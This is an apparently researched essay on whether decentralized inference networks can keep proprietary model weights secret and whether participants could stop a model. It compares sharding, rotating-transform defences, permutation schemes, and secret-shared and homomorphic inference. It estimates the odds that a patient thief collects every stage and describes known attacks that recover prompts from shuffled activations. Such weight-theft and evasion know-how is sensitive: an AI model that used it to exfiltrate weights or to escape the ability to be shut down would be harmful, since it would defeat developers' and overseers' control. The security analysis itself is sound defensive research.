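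This applies mainly to networks that no one controls. If the developer kept the power to approve each machine, as Manifold's design would allow, it could require its own filters and stop unlocking the model when something went wrong. Critics would then have to argue that these controls would fail on strangers' machines, which is a question of security.

The joint monitoring that Long and colleagues suggest would help only if the participants could also stop the model. In principle, stopping a sharded model takes less cooperation than stealing it, because a thief needs every stage, while the model stops if everyone who holds a copy of one particular stage drops out. But Long and colleagues describe a network that assigns stages at random and doesn't tell operators which one they have, so operators who wanted to stop the model would have trouble working out whose help they needed.

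### They need not: open models are what the networks are for

Builders rarely argue against hosting withheld models. Most just design for public ones, as Umbra does. Delphi Digital makes that argument for them, starting from its view that the networks are a hedge against censorship.

One example is Dolphin, whose uncensored open models people have downloaded more than 5 million times. By Dolphin's own count, its network has generated over 3.2 billion tokens. Delphi Digital thinks Dolphin meets a demand that frontier laboratories are "structurally unlikely to host". MeshLLM, which Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey introduced, has no central servers and no cryptocurrency token. It builds on llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models. Neither project needs a laboratory's permission, which may be the main attraction for their users.

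To show why this matters, Delphi Digital imagines that the Chinese developer Z.ai releases GLM-6, an open model that matches the best American models, and that the US government forbids companies to serve it. The large cloud providers comply, and the download site Hugging Face eventually removes the files. Independent operators keep serving the copies they already have, which they can do only because the weights are public. The developer of a proprietary model could receive the same order and, if it controlled the keys, would have to shut the model down on the network too. Customers who joined the network to avoid the developer's prices and rules would still be subject to both.

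The argument is weaker if open models aren't good enough. ai.rud.is describes the open-weight GLM 5.3 as equal in capability to Mythos 5, but presents this as an opinion and cites no test. How good a model needs to be depends on the customer. Someone who wants a chatbot with few restrictions may be happy with an open model that a company would reject for its hardest programming work.

Current customers also reveal little about what other people would buy, because the networks offer almost nothing but open models and so attract people who want them. Delphi Digital doubts that most consumers would leave their existing subscriptions or that large companies will become important customers soon. That is a reason to doubt demand for the networks as they are, but a better model might still bring in new customers.

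### Why answering one objection leaves the others

Two of the sources combine these views in different ways. Long and colleagues believe that a network can keep weights secret but accept that this could be dangerous. Delphi Digital expects networks to serve open models that nobody can stop, and explicitly declines to argue whether that would be good or bad.

If a cryptographic advance let secret-shared inference run with little overhead, the claim that networks cannot keep weights secret would no longer hold. But nobody would gain a way to inspect or stop the model, and people content with open models would have no new reason to switch. If withheld models pulled further ahead of open ones, more customers would want them, which would weaken the claim that networks don't need secret weights. The weights would also become more valuable to thieves and the model more useful to criminals, so the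 other objections would become more serious. If open models caught up, keeping a withheld model off the networks would prevent little harm, because anyone could download something just as capable.

How much power anyone should have to switch off a model is partly a matter of values. Much of the rest depends on facts:

1. How cheaply can someone who has collected disguised pieces of a model make them work together again? Pluralis needs this to cost a large share of the original training, but it has tested the attack only on a model with about a billion parameters.
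2. How much slower and more expensive does secret sharing make a large model when the shares are on machines that communicate over the public internet? Supporters value the proof of secrecy, while Pluralis thinks the computation makes the method impractical.
3. Would operators refrain from pooling what they hold? A network would also have to tell five independent operators from one person with five machines.
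4. Can an owner with unlimited time and physical access get the weights out of an enclave? Manifold's design assumes that the owner can't.
5. Would customers pay enough to cover the extra security and attract operators? A developer would also have to gain enough to justify a risk that it doesn't take in its present data centers.
6. How far do open models lag behind withheld ones, and would hosting withheld models on these networks spread dangerous capabilities or make it harder for governments to oversee computing power? The answers affect both how much harm a network could do and whether it needs secret weights at all.

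## Splitting a model and disguising the pieces

Plain sharding gives each operator real layers in readable form. If a node runs layers 11 to 20, its owner can copy them to a drive without disturbing the service, then try to get the others by leaving and rejoining the network.

### How soon a patient thief has everything

Long and colleagues estimate the chance that one participant collects a whole model this way. Suppose the network splits a model into S stages, keeps R copies of each, and at every time step assigns the copies to nodes chosen at random from a large pool. The thief owns a fraction p of the pool, under several identities, and stays for T time steps.

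Each place has a chance p of going to the thief. A given stage has R places, so the thief gets that stage with a chance of about pR in one step and about pRT in T steps. They need all S stages, which gives:

chance of collecting every stage ≈ (pRT)^S

This approximation works only when pRT is well below 1. The exact expression is [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S. Suppose a model has 20 stages with ten copies of each, and a thief controls 10 nodes in a pool of 10,000, so that p is 0.001. After 100 steps, the thief has a 0.01% chance of having collected all 20 stages. The chance rises to 87% after 500 steps and about 99.9% after 1,000. If each step lasts 30 seconds, 500 steps take a little over four hours. A real network would reassign its machines less often, but it might serve the same model for months.

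An identity check would make it harder to rejoin, but Pluralis wants to avoid a central gatekeeper. It changes the pieces instead.

### Changing the pieces while the model runs

The method, called Unextractable Protocol Models, depends on the arithmetic at the boundary between two stages. The last thing stage A does is multiply a row of activations by a weight matrix V (a grid of numbers). It sends the result to stage B, which begins by multiplying it by another weight matrix, U. The network changes both matrices as follows:

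1. Stage A's node picks a random matrix M and works out its inverse, M⁻¹, which undoes whatever M does.
2. It replaces V with V × M, so that from now on it sends scrambled activations.
3. It sends M and M⁻¹ to stage B's node, which replaces U with M⁻¹ × U. Stage B now unscrambles the activations as it takes them in.
4. Both nodes delete M and M⁻¹ and keep only the new weights.

The network repeats this at regular intervals, applying a new random M on top of all the earlier ones. The model's answers stay the same because M and M⁻¹ cancel out.

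An example with two-by-two matrices shows both effects. Multiplying the row (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) means adding one times the first row to two times the second, which gives (4, 7). The input is always (1, 2) in the table below. The first M turns any pair (a, b) into (−b, a), and the second M swaps the two numbers.

| Pieces | Rows of V in stage A | A sends | Rows of U in stage B | Output |
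|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from time 0 | (2, 1), (1, 3) | (4, 7) | (1, 2), (1, 1) | (11, 15) |
| Both from time 1 | (−1, 2), (−3, 1) | (−7, 4) | (−1, −1), (1, 2) | (11, 15) |
| Both from time 2 | (2, −1), (1, −3) | (4, −7) | (1, 2), (−1, −1) | (11, 15) |
| A from time 0, B from time 2 | (2, 1), (1, 3) | (4, 7) | (1, 2), (−1, −1) | (−3, 1) |

A thief who combines stage A, saved at time 0, with stage B, saved at time 2, gets wrong outputs. To repair the model, they need the product of the two transforms, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. They saw the second transform while running stage B but never received the first. If the two pieces were only one step apart, the thief would have the whole matrix, so new nodes have to wait two steps before they get a stage.

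The flips and swaps in this example would be easy to guess. In Llama 3.2 1B, M is a 2,048-by-2,048 grid of about 4.2 million numbers. Pluralis mostly uses random rotations, which mix each number with all the others. Rotations also keep rounding errors small, and their inverses are easy to compute.

### Skip connections and normalization

The two transforms at a boundary cancel before anything else happens, so most of a stage's inner workings don't affect the method. Two features of large language models do affect it, and one of them helps.

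A transformer, the design behind nearly all these models, adds each layer's input to its output through a skip connection. When the network scrambles the input and output differently, the input must be converted to the output's scrambling before the two can be added, so the method gives each skip connection a matrix that does this. Because that matrix depends on the boundaries at both ends, a saved stage fits only if the stages before and after it come from about the same time. Those stages must also fit their own neighbors, so the thief needs every stage from within three consecutive steps.

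Without skip connections, the weights at the front of a stage would depend only on the boundary before it, and those at the back only on the boundary after it. A thief could then save stages 1 and 2 together on Monday and stages 2 and 3 together on Tuesday, and join Monday's front half of stage 2 to Tuesday's back half.

Long and colleagues derive a formula for each case. Both formulas contain 3pR, which is roughly the chance that the thief holds a given stage at some point in three steps, and T − 2, which is the number of three-step periods in T steps. The last column assumes the same thief as before and 10,000 steps, which take about three and a half days at 30 seconds each.

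| Design | Approximate chance of a full set that fits | Chance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sharding | (pRT)^S | Almost certain |
| Changing pieces, no skip connections | ((T − 2)(3pR)²)^(S − 1) | 99.7% |
| Changing pieces, with skip connections | (T − 2)(3pR)^S | Less than one in a trillion trillion |

In the last formula, time is not raised to a power, so a thief who stays ten times as long has only ten times the chance of success. That hardly helps if the chance was tiny to begin with.

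But this holds only while 3pR is small, say below 0.2. Long and colleagues expect p to lie between 0.00001 and 0.01, and R between 3 and 100. At the top of both ranges, 3pR is 3, and a thief facing 20 stages has a 37% chance in every three-step period, by the exact calculation. To guard against a thief with 1% of its nodes, a network could keep only about six copies of each stage, although it needs copies to serve many customers and to survive dropouts. Pluralis would also keep each machine on the same stage and give priority to the nodes that have waited longest, so a thief couldn't try again every minute or two.

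The formulas also assume that no group of operators is large enough to hold all the stages at once. Such a group would have a complete set of pieces that fit together, whatever the network did to them before or afterwards.

Normalization layers are an obstacle for the method. They rescale each row of activations to a standard size so that the numbers don't grow or shrink from layer to layer. RMSNorm, the kind that Llama models use, divides the row by a measure of its length and then multiplies each number by its own learned weight. If M has stretched the row, RMSNorm divides by the wrong length. Even if the length is right, the learned weights multiply the wrong numbers.

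Pluralis works around this by merging the learned weights into the next weight matrix and giving the layer an extra matrix used only to measure the length. This matrix undoes all the past scrambling except for one secret rotation. A rotation doesn't change length, so (4, 7), (−7, 4) and (4, −7) in the example are equally long. The layer can therefore measure the length correctly without giving its operator a plain record of past transforms. Long and colleagues describe this workaround only for RMSNorm, so a laboratory whose model uses another kind of normalization might have to alter the model first.

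### What the tests measured

To check whether the scrambling damages a model, Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms in a row to two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They then measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. (A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.) At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01.

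At 16 bits, a common precision for running large models, rounding errors piled up until the models were useless. Pluralis solved this by applying each transform to a more precise copy of the weights kept on disk, then loading a rounded version into the graphics processor. This kept the errors negligible. By the paper's own estimate, a year of transforms every 30 seconds would leave a relative error of no more than about one part in 10,000.

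The copy on disk may be harder to manage for a large model. In the c0mpute demonstration described earlier, each graphics card held an average of 106 billion weights. A 64-bit copy of those weights would take up about 850 GB, and a node would have to read and rewrite all of it at every step. At 30 seconds per step, the node would have to read about 28 GB per second and write just as much, which is faster than an ordinary solid-state drive can run. The network could change the pieces less often, but then three consecutive steps would last longer, giving a thief more time to collect matching stages.

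Long and colleagues report that a transform every 30 seconds increases latency for Llama 3.2 1B by 3%, bandwidth by 0.1% and graphics memory by 10%. They don't explain how they arrive at 3%. One transform takes about 0.05 seconds on an Nvidia A100, which is less than 0.2% of the interval, so the 3% presumably covers several transforms.

The bandwidth figure assumes a busy network that processes four texts of 1,024 tokens at a time. With one user receiving 30 tokens per second, a node sends about 1.8 million numbers in 30 seconds. A single transform adds 4.2 million, which would more than triple the traffic. M is only a few megabytes for a model this small, but its size grows with the square of the row length. With rows of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, a node would have to send about 134 MB every 30 seconds, which would strain many home connections.

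Pluralis also needs the method to work during training. It trained GPT-2 models of three sizes with and without rotations, and the final losses differed by no more than 0.01. This result matters less to a laboratory that has already trained its model elsewhere.

In the most important experiment, Long and colleagues gave a simulated thief every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, each taken at a different time. The assembled model had a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as a model with random weights. The researchers then retrained it on web text. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a model to that level from scratch, and reaching 17 took at least 80%.

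The mismatched pieces therefore saved some of the work, but less than half. When the transforms stretched the numbers as well as rotating them, retraining to 17 took about as much work as starting over. But stretching lets rounding errors grow much faster and can make training unstable, so rotations are the practical choice.

### How much the 60% figure can bear

The 60% that Pluralis measured is relative to the cost of training a fresh model to the same perplexity on web text, not to what Meta spent on Llama. Even a perplexity of 17 takes only 20 billion tokens, far fewer than Meta used. Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether the repaired model could still write programs or follow instructions. A thief who wanted all of Llama's abilities back might have to spend more than the test suggests. Nobody has measured how much of a frontier model's later training would survive in mismatched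 pieces.

The number of broken boundaries probably matters too. In the experiment, each layer was its own stage, so every boundary between layers was broken. A network that split a model among seven cards would have only six broken boundaries, with long runs of intact layers between them. Long and colleagues mention in an appendix that with only a few broken boundaries, the best settings for retraining were closer to those for ordinary fine-tuning, which usually needs far less data than training from scratch. They show results only for many boundaries. Splitting the model into more stages could make it better protected, but it would also run more slowly.

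The thief in the test also made little use of what a real thief would know. The retraining adjusted about a billion weights, but a real thief would know that a broken boundary lacks one matrix of 4.2 million numbers. Long and colleagues report no test of a retraining attack that concentrates on the missing matrices, which might require much less than 60%.

The paper does consider a more direct attack. A thief who saw the same data cross a boundary at both times could calculate the bridge matrix instead of training it, and so steal the model at almost no cost. The paper argues that this is very unlikely when a network sends varied data to its pipelines at random. A thief could try to force the same numbers through by sending false activations, but the network could compare these with the activations from other copies of the stage and expel the thief's node if they didn't match. The paper describes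 these checks but doesn't test them.

The reply is more convincing for training than for a public chatbot. In training, whoever runs the network chooses the data and the model's weights change between steps, whereas in inference the weights are fixed and customers choose what to send. Many applications put the same standard instructions before every request, and nobody can stop a customer from asking the same question twice. The network would need a defense against ordinary repetition, and the paper doesn't offer one.

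The method depends on step 4, in which the two nodes delete M. If operators on both sides of a stage save every transform, they can bring any old copy of that stage up to date, and the limit of three steps no longer applies. All copies of a stage presumably have to use the same transforms, or the network couldn't swap one copy for another. With ten copies of each stage, 20 machines would then hold each M, and one dishonest owner on each side would be enough to keep old copies up to date.

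Nobody can check from outside whether an operator has deleted a number. Long and colleagues assume that the network verifies each node's activations, but a node that secretly saves M sends the same activations as an honest one. The software could run in an enclave that erases M, but then secrecy would depend on the enclave, and an operator who could defeat it might be able to read the weights directly. The paper assumes that the nodes delete M and, more generally, that most participants are honest.

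All the experiments ran on single machines that simulated a network, so they don't show what happens when a node disconnects halfway through a transform or when an operator learns something from the timing of messages. Reviewers accepted the paper for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, but no outside group appears to have published an attack on the method or repeated the experiments. That is normal for such a recent idea, though a laboratory would want several years of failed attacks before it trusted the method with a valuable model.

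Even so, the method improves on plain sharding. A curious operator with one node could no longer build a working model just by rejoining and saving files, as long as the other operators deleted their transforms. A group of operators who kept their transforms, or a state-backed thief who could buy a few dozen nodes, would face a much weaker obstacle than the formulas imply.

### Shuffling a whole model

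An older and simpler disguise changes only the order of the numbers. *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) proposed it for developers who rent a cloud server but don't want the cloud company to have their model. The developer shuffles the rows and columns of each weight matrix in a secret order and gives the complete shuffled model to the server. Customers receive the embedding table and two keys. One key shuffles their input before they send it, and the other puts the output back in order. Inside the model, the shuffles cancel out the way M and M⁻¹ do.

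Yuan and colleagues tested this protocol, known as STIP, on models with up to 70 billion parameters, and it ran at close to the speed of ordinary cloud service. They argue that the server can't recover the weights because it would have to guess the right order. Llama 2 7B has rows of 4,096 numbers, which can be arranged in more orders than anyone could try. When they ran a shuffled GPT-2 without the keys, it produced gibberish.

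But the server doesn't need the original order to use the model. Yuan and colleagues prove that the shuffled model gives exactly the right answers to anyone who has the two keys, and every customer has them. An operator who signs up as a customer therefore has a complete working copy, which they can run and retrain without the developer. Yuan and colleagues do discuss a server that poses as a customer, but they see a risk only to other customers' prompts. They maintain that the weights stay safe because the server still doesn't know their original order. That may be enough for a developer who trusts the cloud company not to run a copy, but it isn't enough on a network run by strangers.

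Dria, a company that builds a permissionless inference network, still proposes STIP for such networks in *Towards Feasible, Private, Distributed LLM Inference*, and claims that it protects against attempts to recover the original weights. Dria admits that it can't prevent a customer from becoming an operator, so it proposes changing the shuffles regularly. This could protect the prompts of later customers, but an operator who has saved one version of the model with its matching keys can keep using that version after the shuffles change.

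Supporters of shuffling often cite the number of possible orders. *PermLLM* (2024), which shuffles intermediate results rather than a stored model, acknowledges that it has no mathematical proof of secrecy. It relies instead on the number of possible arrangements, which exceeds 2^117 for even the smallest set of numbers it reveals.

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a number can mean little. It presented an attack that reconstructs a user's prompt almost perfectly from a model's activations. The attack also worked against several kinds of shuffling and added noise. A companion paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took activations from six layers and shuffled both the order of the tokens and the numbers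 within each token's row. For every layer, they recovered at least 97.6% of 1,000 test prompts exactly.

Because a language model processes text from left to right, an attacker can test candidates for one token at a time and compare the results in a way that ignores how the numbers are arranged. The defenders had calculated how long it would take to undo the shuffle, but this attack doesn't require undoing it.

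These results concern prompts, not weights. The attacker in *Hidden No More* already has the model, because it is open, and is trying to recover customers' prompts. Neither paper shows an attacker recovering the original order of a secret model's weights. Under STIP, the server has everything except the embedding table, but withholding that table wouldn't stop an operator from running the rest of the model. Thomas and colleagues point out that many models use the same table again at the output, where the server holds a shuffled version of it. If a model doesn't reuse the table, the server can assemble one from the requests it sees.

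The attack doesn't directly apply to Unextractable Protocol Models, because a rotation mixes the numbers instead of rearranging them and each node has only one stage. But Pluralis also argues partly from the number of possible transforms, and experience with shuffling is a reason not to give that argument much weight.

In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues propose a replacement for the schemes they broke. It gives each node only some of a prompt's tokens, to keep any node from reconstructing the rest. The nodes can still read the weights they compute with, which is acceptable for an open model but not for a proprietary one. Even for prompts, they claim only that the known attacks fail, not that they can prove secrecy.

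## What secret-shared inference costs over the public internet

Secret sharing provably keeps the weights secret as long as the operators don't pool their shares, but it requires them to exchange far more messages. A network that leaves its weights readable provides a baseline for measuring how much speed they would lose.

### The speed of a plainly sharded model

Each node in a plainly sharded network sends the next one a row of activations for every token. A row of 16,384 two-byte numbers takes up about 32 KB. A connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) can send that in less than 3 milliseconds, but round trip times in c0mpute's main demonstration ranged from 22 to 75 milliseconds, so distance mattered much more than the amount of data.

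Prime Intellect, a decentralized AI company, considers pipeline sharding the best fit for decentralized inference networks because it needs so little communication, but nodes sit idle while they wait their turn. To limit the delay, MeshLLM lets a machine with a round trip time above 80 milliseconds send requests but not hold part of a split model, according to its documentation, *mesh llm*.

Petals managed about one token per second, and c0mpute's first attempt with GLM-5.2 was not much faster. Its developer, leyten, in *Shard*, records what each later change achieved:

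| Change | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| One token per trip through the nodes | 1.87 |
| A small model proposes several tokens for each trip | 1.99 |
| The last node replies directly to the coordinator | 2.94 |
| Many trips overlap | 16.6 |
| The small model runs faster | About 30 |

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens for the large model to check. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France", and the draft model proposes "is", "Paris", "and" and "the". The large model can check all four in one pass, because it has the whole candidate text and can compute its own choice at every position at once. If its choices match the first three tokens but its fourth is "its" instead of "the", the network keeps the three matching tokens and adds "its". One pass has then produced four tokens, and the text is the same as if the large model had generated it alone.

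This alone barely helped c0mpute. The big improvement came when the coordinator stopped waiting for each reply and kept many batches of guesses moving through the nodes at once. Internet delays then took up only about 5% of the running time.

These are leyten's own measurements, published with records of each card's identifier, location and connection delays. They show that only six of the seven graphics cards held layers of GLM-5.2, about 124 billion weights each, while the seventh ran the draft model. Baseten's *How we built the world’s fastest API for GLM-5.2* claims more than 280 tokens per second for the same model on Nvidia's data-center hardware. A plainly sharded network can therefore run at about a ninth of the speed of a very good data center, which is fast enough for a chatbot.

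### Multiplying numbers that nobody can read

In the earlier example of additive secret sharing, the shares added up to the secret in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 99. Real systems do the same with much larger numbers, usually 64 bits long. Suppose two operators hold shares of a weight of 6 and an activation of 7. The first has 81 and 40, and the second has 25 and 67.

To add the two secrets, each operator adds their own shares, without sending anything to the other. The first gets 121, which counts as 21, and the second gets 92. These add up to 113, which counts as 13, the right answer.

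Multiplication doesn't work this way. If each operator multiplies their own two shares, the results add up to 15 instead of 42. The correct product also includes each operator's share of the weight times the other's share of the activation, and neither operator can calculate these terms alone.

Most systems solve this with a method Donald Beaver published in 1991. Before the computation starts, a dealer picks two random numbers, a and b, multiplies them to get c, and splits all three into shares. Cryptographers call this set a Beaver triple.

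| Number | Hidden value | First operator's share | Second operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 | 81 | 25 |
| Activation | 7 | 40 | 67 |
| a | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| b | 4 | 90 | 14 |
| c = a × b | 8 | 71 | 37 |

The operators then multiply the weight by the activation as follows:

1. Each operator subtracts their share of a from their share of the weight, and their share of b from their share of the activation. The first operator gets 31 and 50, and the second gets 73 and 53.
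2. They send each other these results and add them up. Both now know that the weight minus a is 4 and that the activation minus b is 3.
3. The first operator calculates c + 4b + 3a from their own shares: 71 + 360 + 150 = 581, which counts as 81. The second does the same and adds 4 × 3, which gives 37 + 56 + 156 + 12 = 261, or 61.
4. The new shares, 81 and 61, add up to 142, which counts as 42.

This works because the weight is a + 4 and the activation is b + 3, so their product is ab + 4b + 3a + 12. The operators learn the 4 and the 3, but they can't infer anything about the weight or the activation from them because a and b are random and secret. They can't safely reuse the triple for a second pair of secrets, because comparing the two sets of results would reveal how much the secrets differ.

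Only step 2 uses the network. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a round of messages, so the operators can do a whole matrix multiplication in one round. The number of rounds depends on how many steps have to wait for an earlier result, and a language model has many such steps.

Somebody also has to supply the triples. *Comet* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies on a trusted third party, and mentions slower cryptographic methods that do without one. For a withheld model, the developer could supply the triples, since it already knows the weights. It would then have to supply fresh ones for as long as the network ran the model.

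### Why softmax and normalization need so many messages

Much of a language model's work requires operations other than addition and multiplication. Activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, depend on whether a number is negative. Suppose 0 to 49 stand for zero and positive numbers, and 50 to 99 for negative ones. The shares 81 and 61 add up to 42 modulo 100, which is positive, while 81 and 11 add up to 92, which stands for −8. The first operator holds 81 in both cases, so it can't tell whether the number is negative. To find the sign without revealing the number, the operators can convert it into shares of binary digits and compute the carries between digits, which takes several rounds of messages.

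Softmax, which turns a row of scores into fractions that add up to 1, is worse. The operators usually start by finding the largest score. If they compare 512 scores in pairs, this takes nine stages, each with its own rounds of messages. They then approximate exponentials and a division with long chains of multiplications. Normalization also needs a square root and a division.

Even ordinary multiplication causes extra work, because the shares are whole numbers. A system that keeps two decimal places stores 1.25 as 125. The square of 125 is 15,625, so the operators have to drop the last two digits to get back to two decimal places. To drop digits from shares, they again have to account for what carries over.

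Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes*, report that the protocols for such functions take more than a hundred rounds. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, find that matrix multiplication can run fast on graphics processors, but that these functions and the rescaling remain the bottleneck. Together, the functions and rescaling took up 56% of the running time when an earlier system, Sigma, ran the small language model BERT-Base.

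Sigma and FuseFSS avoid many of the rounds by using function secret sharing. A dealer prepares a pair of keys for each comparison in advance. The operators reveal the number with a random mask added, and each uses its key to compute a share of the answer on its own. But each key works only once, and a single query can use up many gigabytes of keys.

### From rounds to minutes

A rough calculation shows what this means over the internet. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer takes ten rounds of messages. That is optimistic, since it allows only one round for each of the ten main steps in a typical layer: normalizing, computing three sets of attention inputs together, scoring, softmax, combining, projecting, normalizing again, expanding, applying the activation function and contracting. At 70 milliseconds per round, the operators wait:

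60 layers × 10 rounds × 0.07 seconds = 42 seconds per token

If the parties also exchange 1 GB of data per token over a 100 Mbps connection, each token takes another 80 seconds. A 500-token answer would then take 17 hours, compared with about 17 seconds at c0mpute's speed.

*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) provides figures that can replace the assumed ten rounds. It estimates how long BERT-Base, which has 12 layers, would take on networks with the same bandwidth but different delays. A protocol that converts shares into binary digits would take 5.2 seconds with a round trip time of 0.02 milliseconds and 182 seconds with one of 70 milliseconds. The difference equals about 2,530 waits of 70 milliseconds, or 210 per layer. Sigma's protocol would go from 1.3 to 33 seconds, which implies about 38 waits per layer.

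| Protocol | Waits per layer | Waiting time per token with 60 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 10 | 42 seconds |
| Function secret sharing | 38 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Conversion to binary digits | 210 | 14 minutes 42 seconds |

Even 38 waits per layer may be too low. Ma and colleagues project FuseFSS's running times for two network delays, and applying the same calculation to those times gives about 125. A large model's layers also differ from BERT's, so these figures only indicate the rough scale.

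The assumed gigabyte of data looks about right. FuseFSS needed 0.89 GB to run BERT-Base on 128 tokens, or about 7 MB per token. BERT-Base has rows of 768 numbers. Scaling in proportion to 60 layers and rows of 16,384 numbers gives about 740 MB per token. FuseFSS also used 13.7 GB of keys, which scales to more than 11 GB per token. The dealer could deliver these in advance, but a busy network still couldn't produce tokens faster than it received keys, and at 100 Mbps the keys for one token would take 15 minutes to arrive.

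### What researchers have measured

Yan and colleagues' tests are the most relevant because they secret-share both the weights and the prompt. The tests used two servers with one Nvidia A100 each and a link of 5 gigabits per second, much faster than most home connections. Puma, an older system, took 66 minutes to generate 16 tokens (about a dozen words) with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 after a 512-token prompt.

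The two servers exchanged 2,072 GB, or about 130 GB per token. Seven billion weights of eight bytes each take up 56 GB, so if each server sent the other a masked copy of every weight for every token, they would exchange 112 GB per token. This suggests that most of the traffic consisted of the same weights, masked and sent again for each token. Since the weights don't change during inference, a better protocol could mask and exchange them once, then use fresh random numbers only for the activations.

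Comet reduces traffic by skipping the multiplications that lead to zeros, which make up most of the activation function's results in models that use ReLU. A small predictor, also secret-shared, estimates where the zeros will be. The servers learn how many zeros there are but not where. This shortened the test to 24 minutes but lowered average accuracy by about 1.5%. It also required a version of Llama 2 retrained to use ReLU. On a 100 Mbps link, Comet still took more than three hours to produce a single token.

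The table compares these results with tests of smaller models. BERT-Base has only 110 million parameters and analyzes text instead of generating it.

| Test | Machines and network | Time and data |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: Llama 2 7B, 16 tokens, with Puma | Two A100 servers, 5 gigabits per second | 66 minutes; 2,072 GB |
| Same test with Comet | Same | 24 minutes; 659 GB |
| One token with Comet | Same servers, 100 Mbps | 195 minutes |
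| Ma and colleagues: GPT-2, one pass over 128 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000 cards, no internet delay | 1.1 seconds; 0.8 GB, plus 11.9 GB of keys |
| Same test with GPT-Neo | Same | 5.1 seconds; 3.9 GB, plus 65.7 GB of keys |
| Huang and colleagues: BERT-Base, one pass over 128 tokens, function secret sharing | A6000 cards, simulated link with 70 ms delay and 560 Mbps | 47 seconds if the keys are ready; 301 seconds if not |
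| Same test, conversion to binary digits | Same | 232 seconds if the triples are ready; 243 seconds if not |
| Same test, homomorphic encryption | One A6000 card | 149 seconds (estimate) |

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The customer sends an encrypted prompt, the server does all the work alone, and only the customer can decrypt the answer. This avoids the rounds of messages, so distance hardly matters, but it requires a great deal of computation. Huang and colleagues had to estimate BERT-Base's running time because the model's largest layer would have needed about 112 GB of GPU memory.

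A more basic problem for a withheld model is that the usual design leaves the server's copy of the weights readable, and on a decentralized network the operator owns the server. The developer could encrypt the weights too, but multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Somebody other than the operator would also have to hold the decryption key and decrypt every answer.

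Much of this research protects the customer's prompt but leaves the weights readable on the server. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, though their method also works with secret-shared weights. Li and colleagues hide the weights from the customer but not from the company that runs the server. Systems that hide the weights from the machines doing the computation include Comet and *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026), a design in which several organizations secret-share their own models and combine the answers. A fast result for "private inference" is therefore no evidence that an operator could run a model with secret weights at that speed.

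Most of these systems also rely on operators to follow the protocol, but an operator on an open network could send false numbers. Some protocols detect this, but the checks add overhead.

### Eight terabytes per operator

Shares take up much more space than the weights they hide. A model with a trillion weights needs 2 TB at two bytes per weight, so a network that splits it into 20 stages without secret sharing could put 100 GB on each machine. With additive sharing, each operator holds a 64-bit share of every weight, which comes to 8 TB. Many three-party protocols use replicated sharing, in which the owner splits each number into three shares and gives each party two of them, so each party needs 16 TB.

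Developers can compress weights to save memory, but shares have to look completely random, so they can't be compressed the same way. c0mpute ran GLM-5.2 at about four bits per weight, or roughly 370 GB for the whole model. A 64-bit share of every weight would take almost 6 TB per operator. Small machines can take part in plain sharding, but secret sharing requires each operator to have room for several times the whole model.

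A network could also divide the shares into stages. With 20 stages and three operators per stage, each machine would hold 400 GB of additive shares. Smaller machines could then take part again, but the network would need 60 of them, and together they would store 24 TB for a 2 TB model.

Packed secret sharing reduces storage by putting several numbers into one share. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on Shamir's method, which hides a number as a point on a curve and gives each party a different point on that curve. With enough of these points, the parties can reconstruct the curve and recover the number. The packed version hides several numbers on the same curve.

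Packing also reduces the number of colluding parties the protocol can withstand. With 63 parties, the ordinary version withstands 31 who pool their shares. Packing eight numbers into each share lowers that to 24, but cuts storage for a trillion weights from 8 TB to 1 TB per party. With 11 parties and two numbers per share, the protocol withstands four colluders instead of five, and each party stores 4 TB.

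Zhang and colleagues tested their protocol on image-recognition networks, which are much smaller than language models. Compared with an earlier protocol for large groups, it reduced the total data sent by a factor of up to 6.8, but reduced the total running time by a factor of at most 1.8, because sending less data doesn't shorten the wait for each message.

### Models that use only some of their weights

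Many large models save work with a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. A layer that uses eight of its 256 experts per token does 1/32 of the work of running them all.

Secret sharing makes this difficult because the router's choice of experts has to stay secret too. If the operators learn which experts to run, they learn something about the prompt. They can prevent this leak by running all the experts and secretly discarding most of the results, but then they lose the whole saving.

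*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs only the expert that the router picks. The server multiplies each expert's weights by an encrypted 1 if the router picked that expert, or an encrypted 0 if it didn't, and adds up the results. The sum is an encrypted copy of the chosen expert, which the server runs without knowing which one it is. A model 63 times as large took only about 15 times as long. But the server still has to process every expert's weights to make the selection, and it can read them all. If the weights were secret-shared, the operators would have to exchange further messages to select an expert.

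*SecureRouter* (2026) keeps the choice secret with oblivious transfer, which lets a receiver get one item from a list without the sender learning which. In the form Li and colleagues describe, traffic grows with the size of the list, so fetching one expert out of 256 would require sending enough data for all 256.

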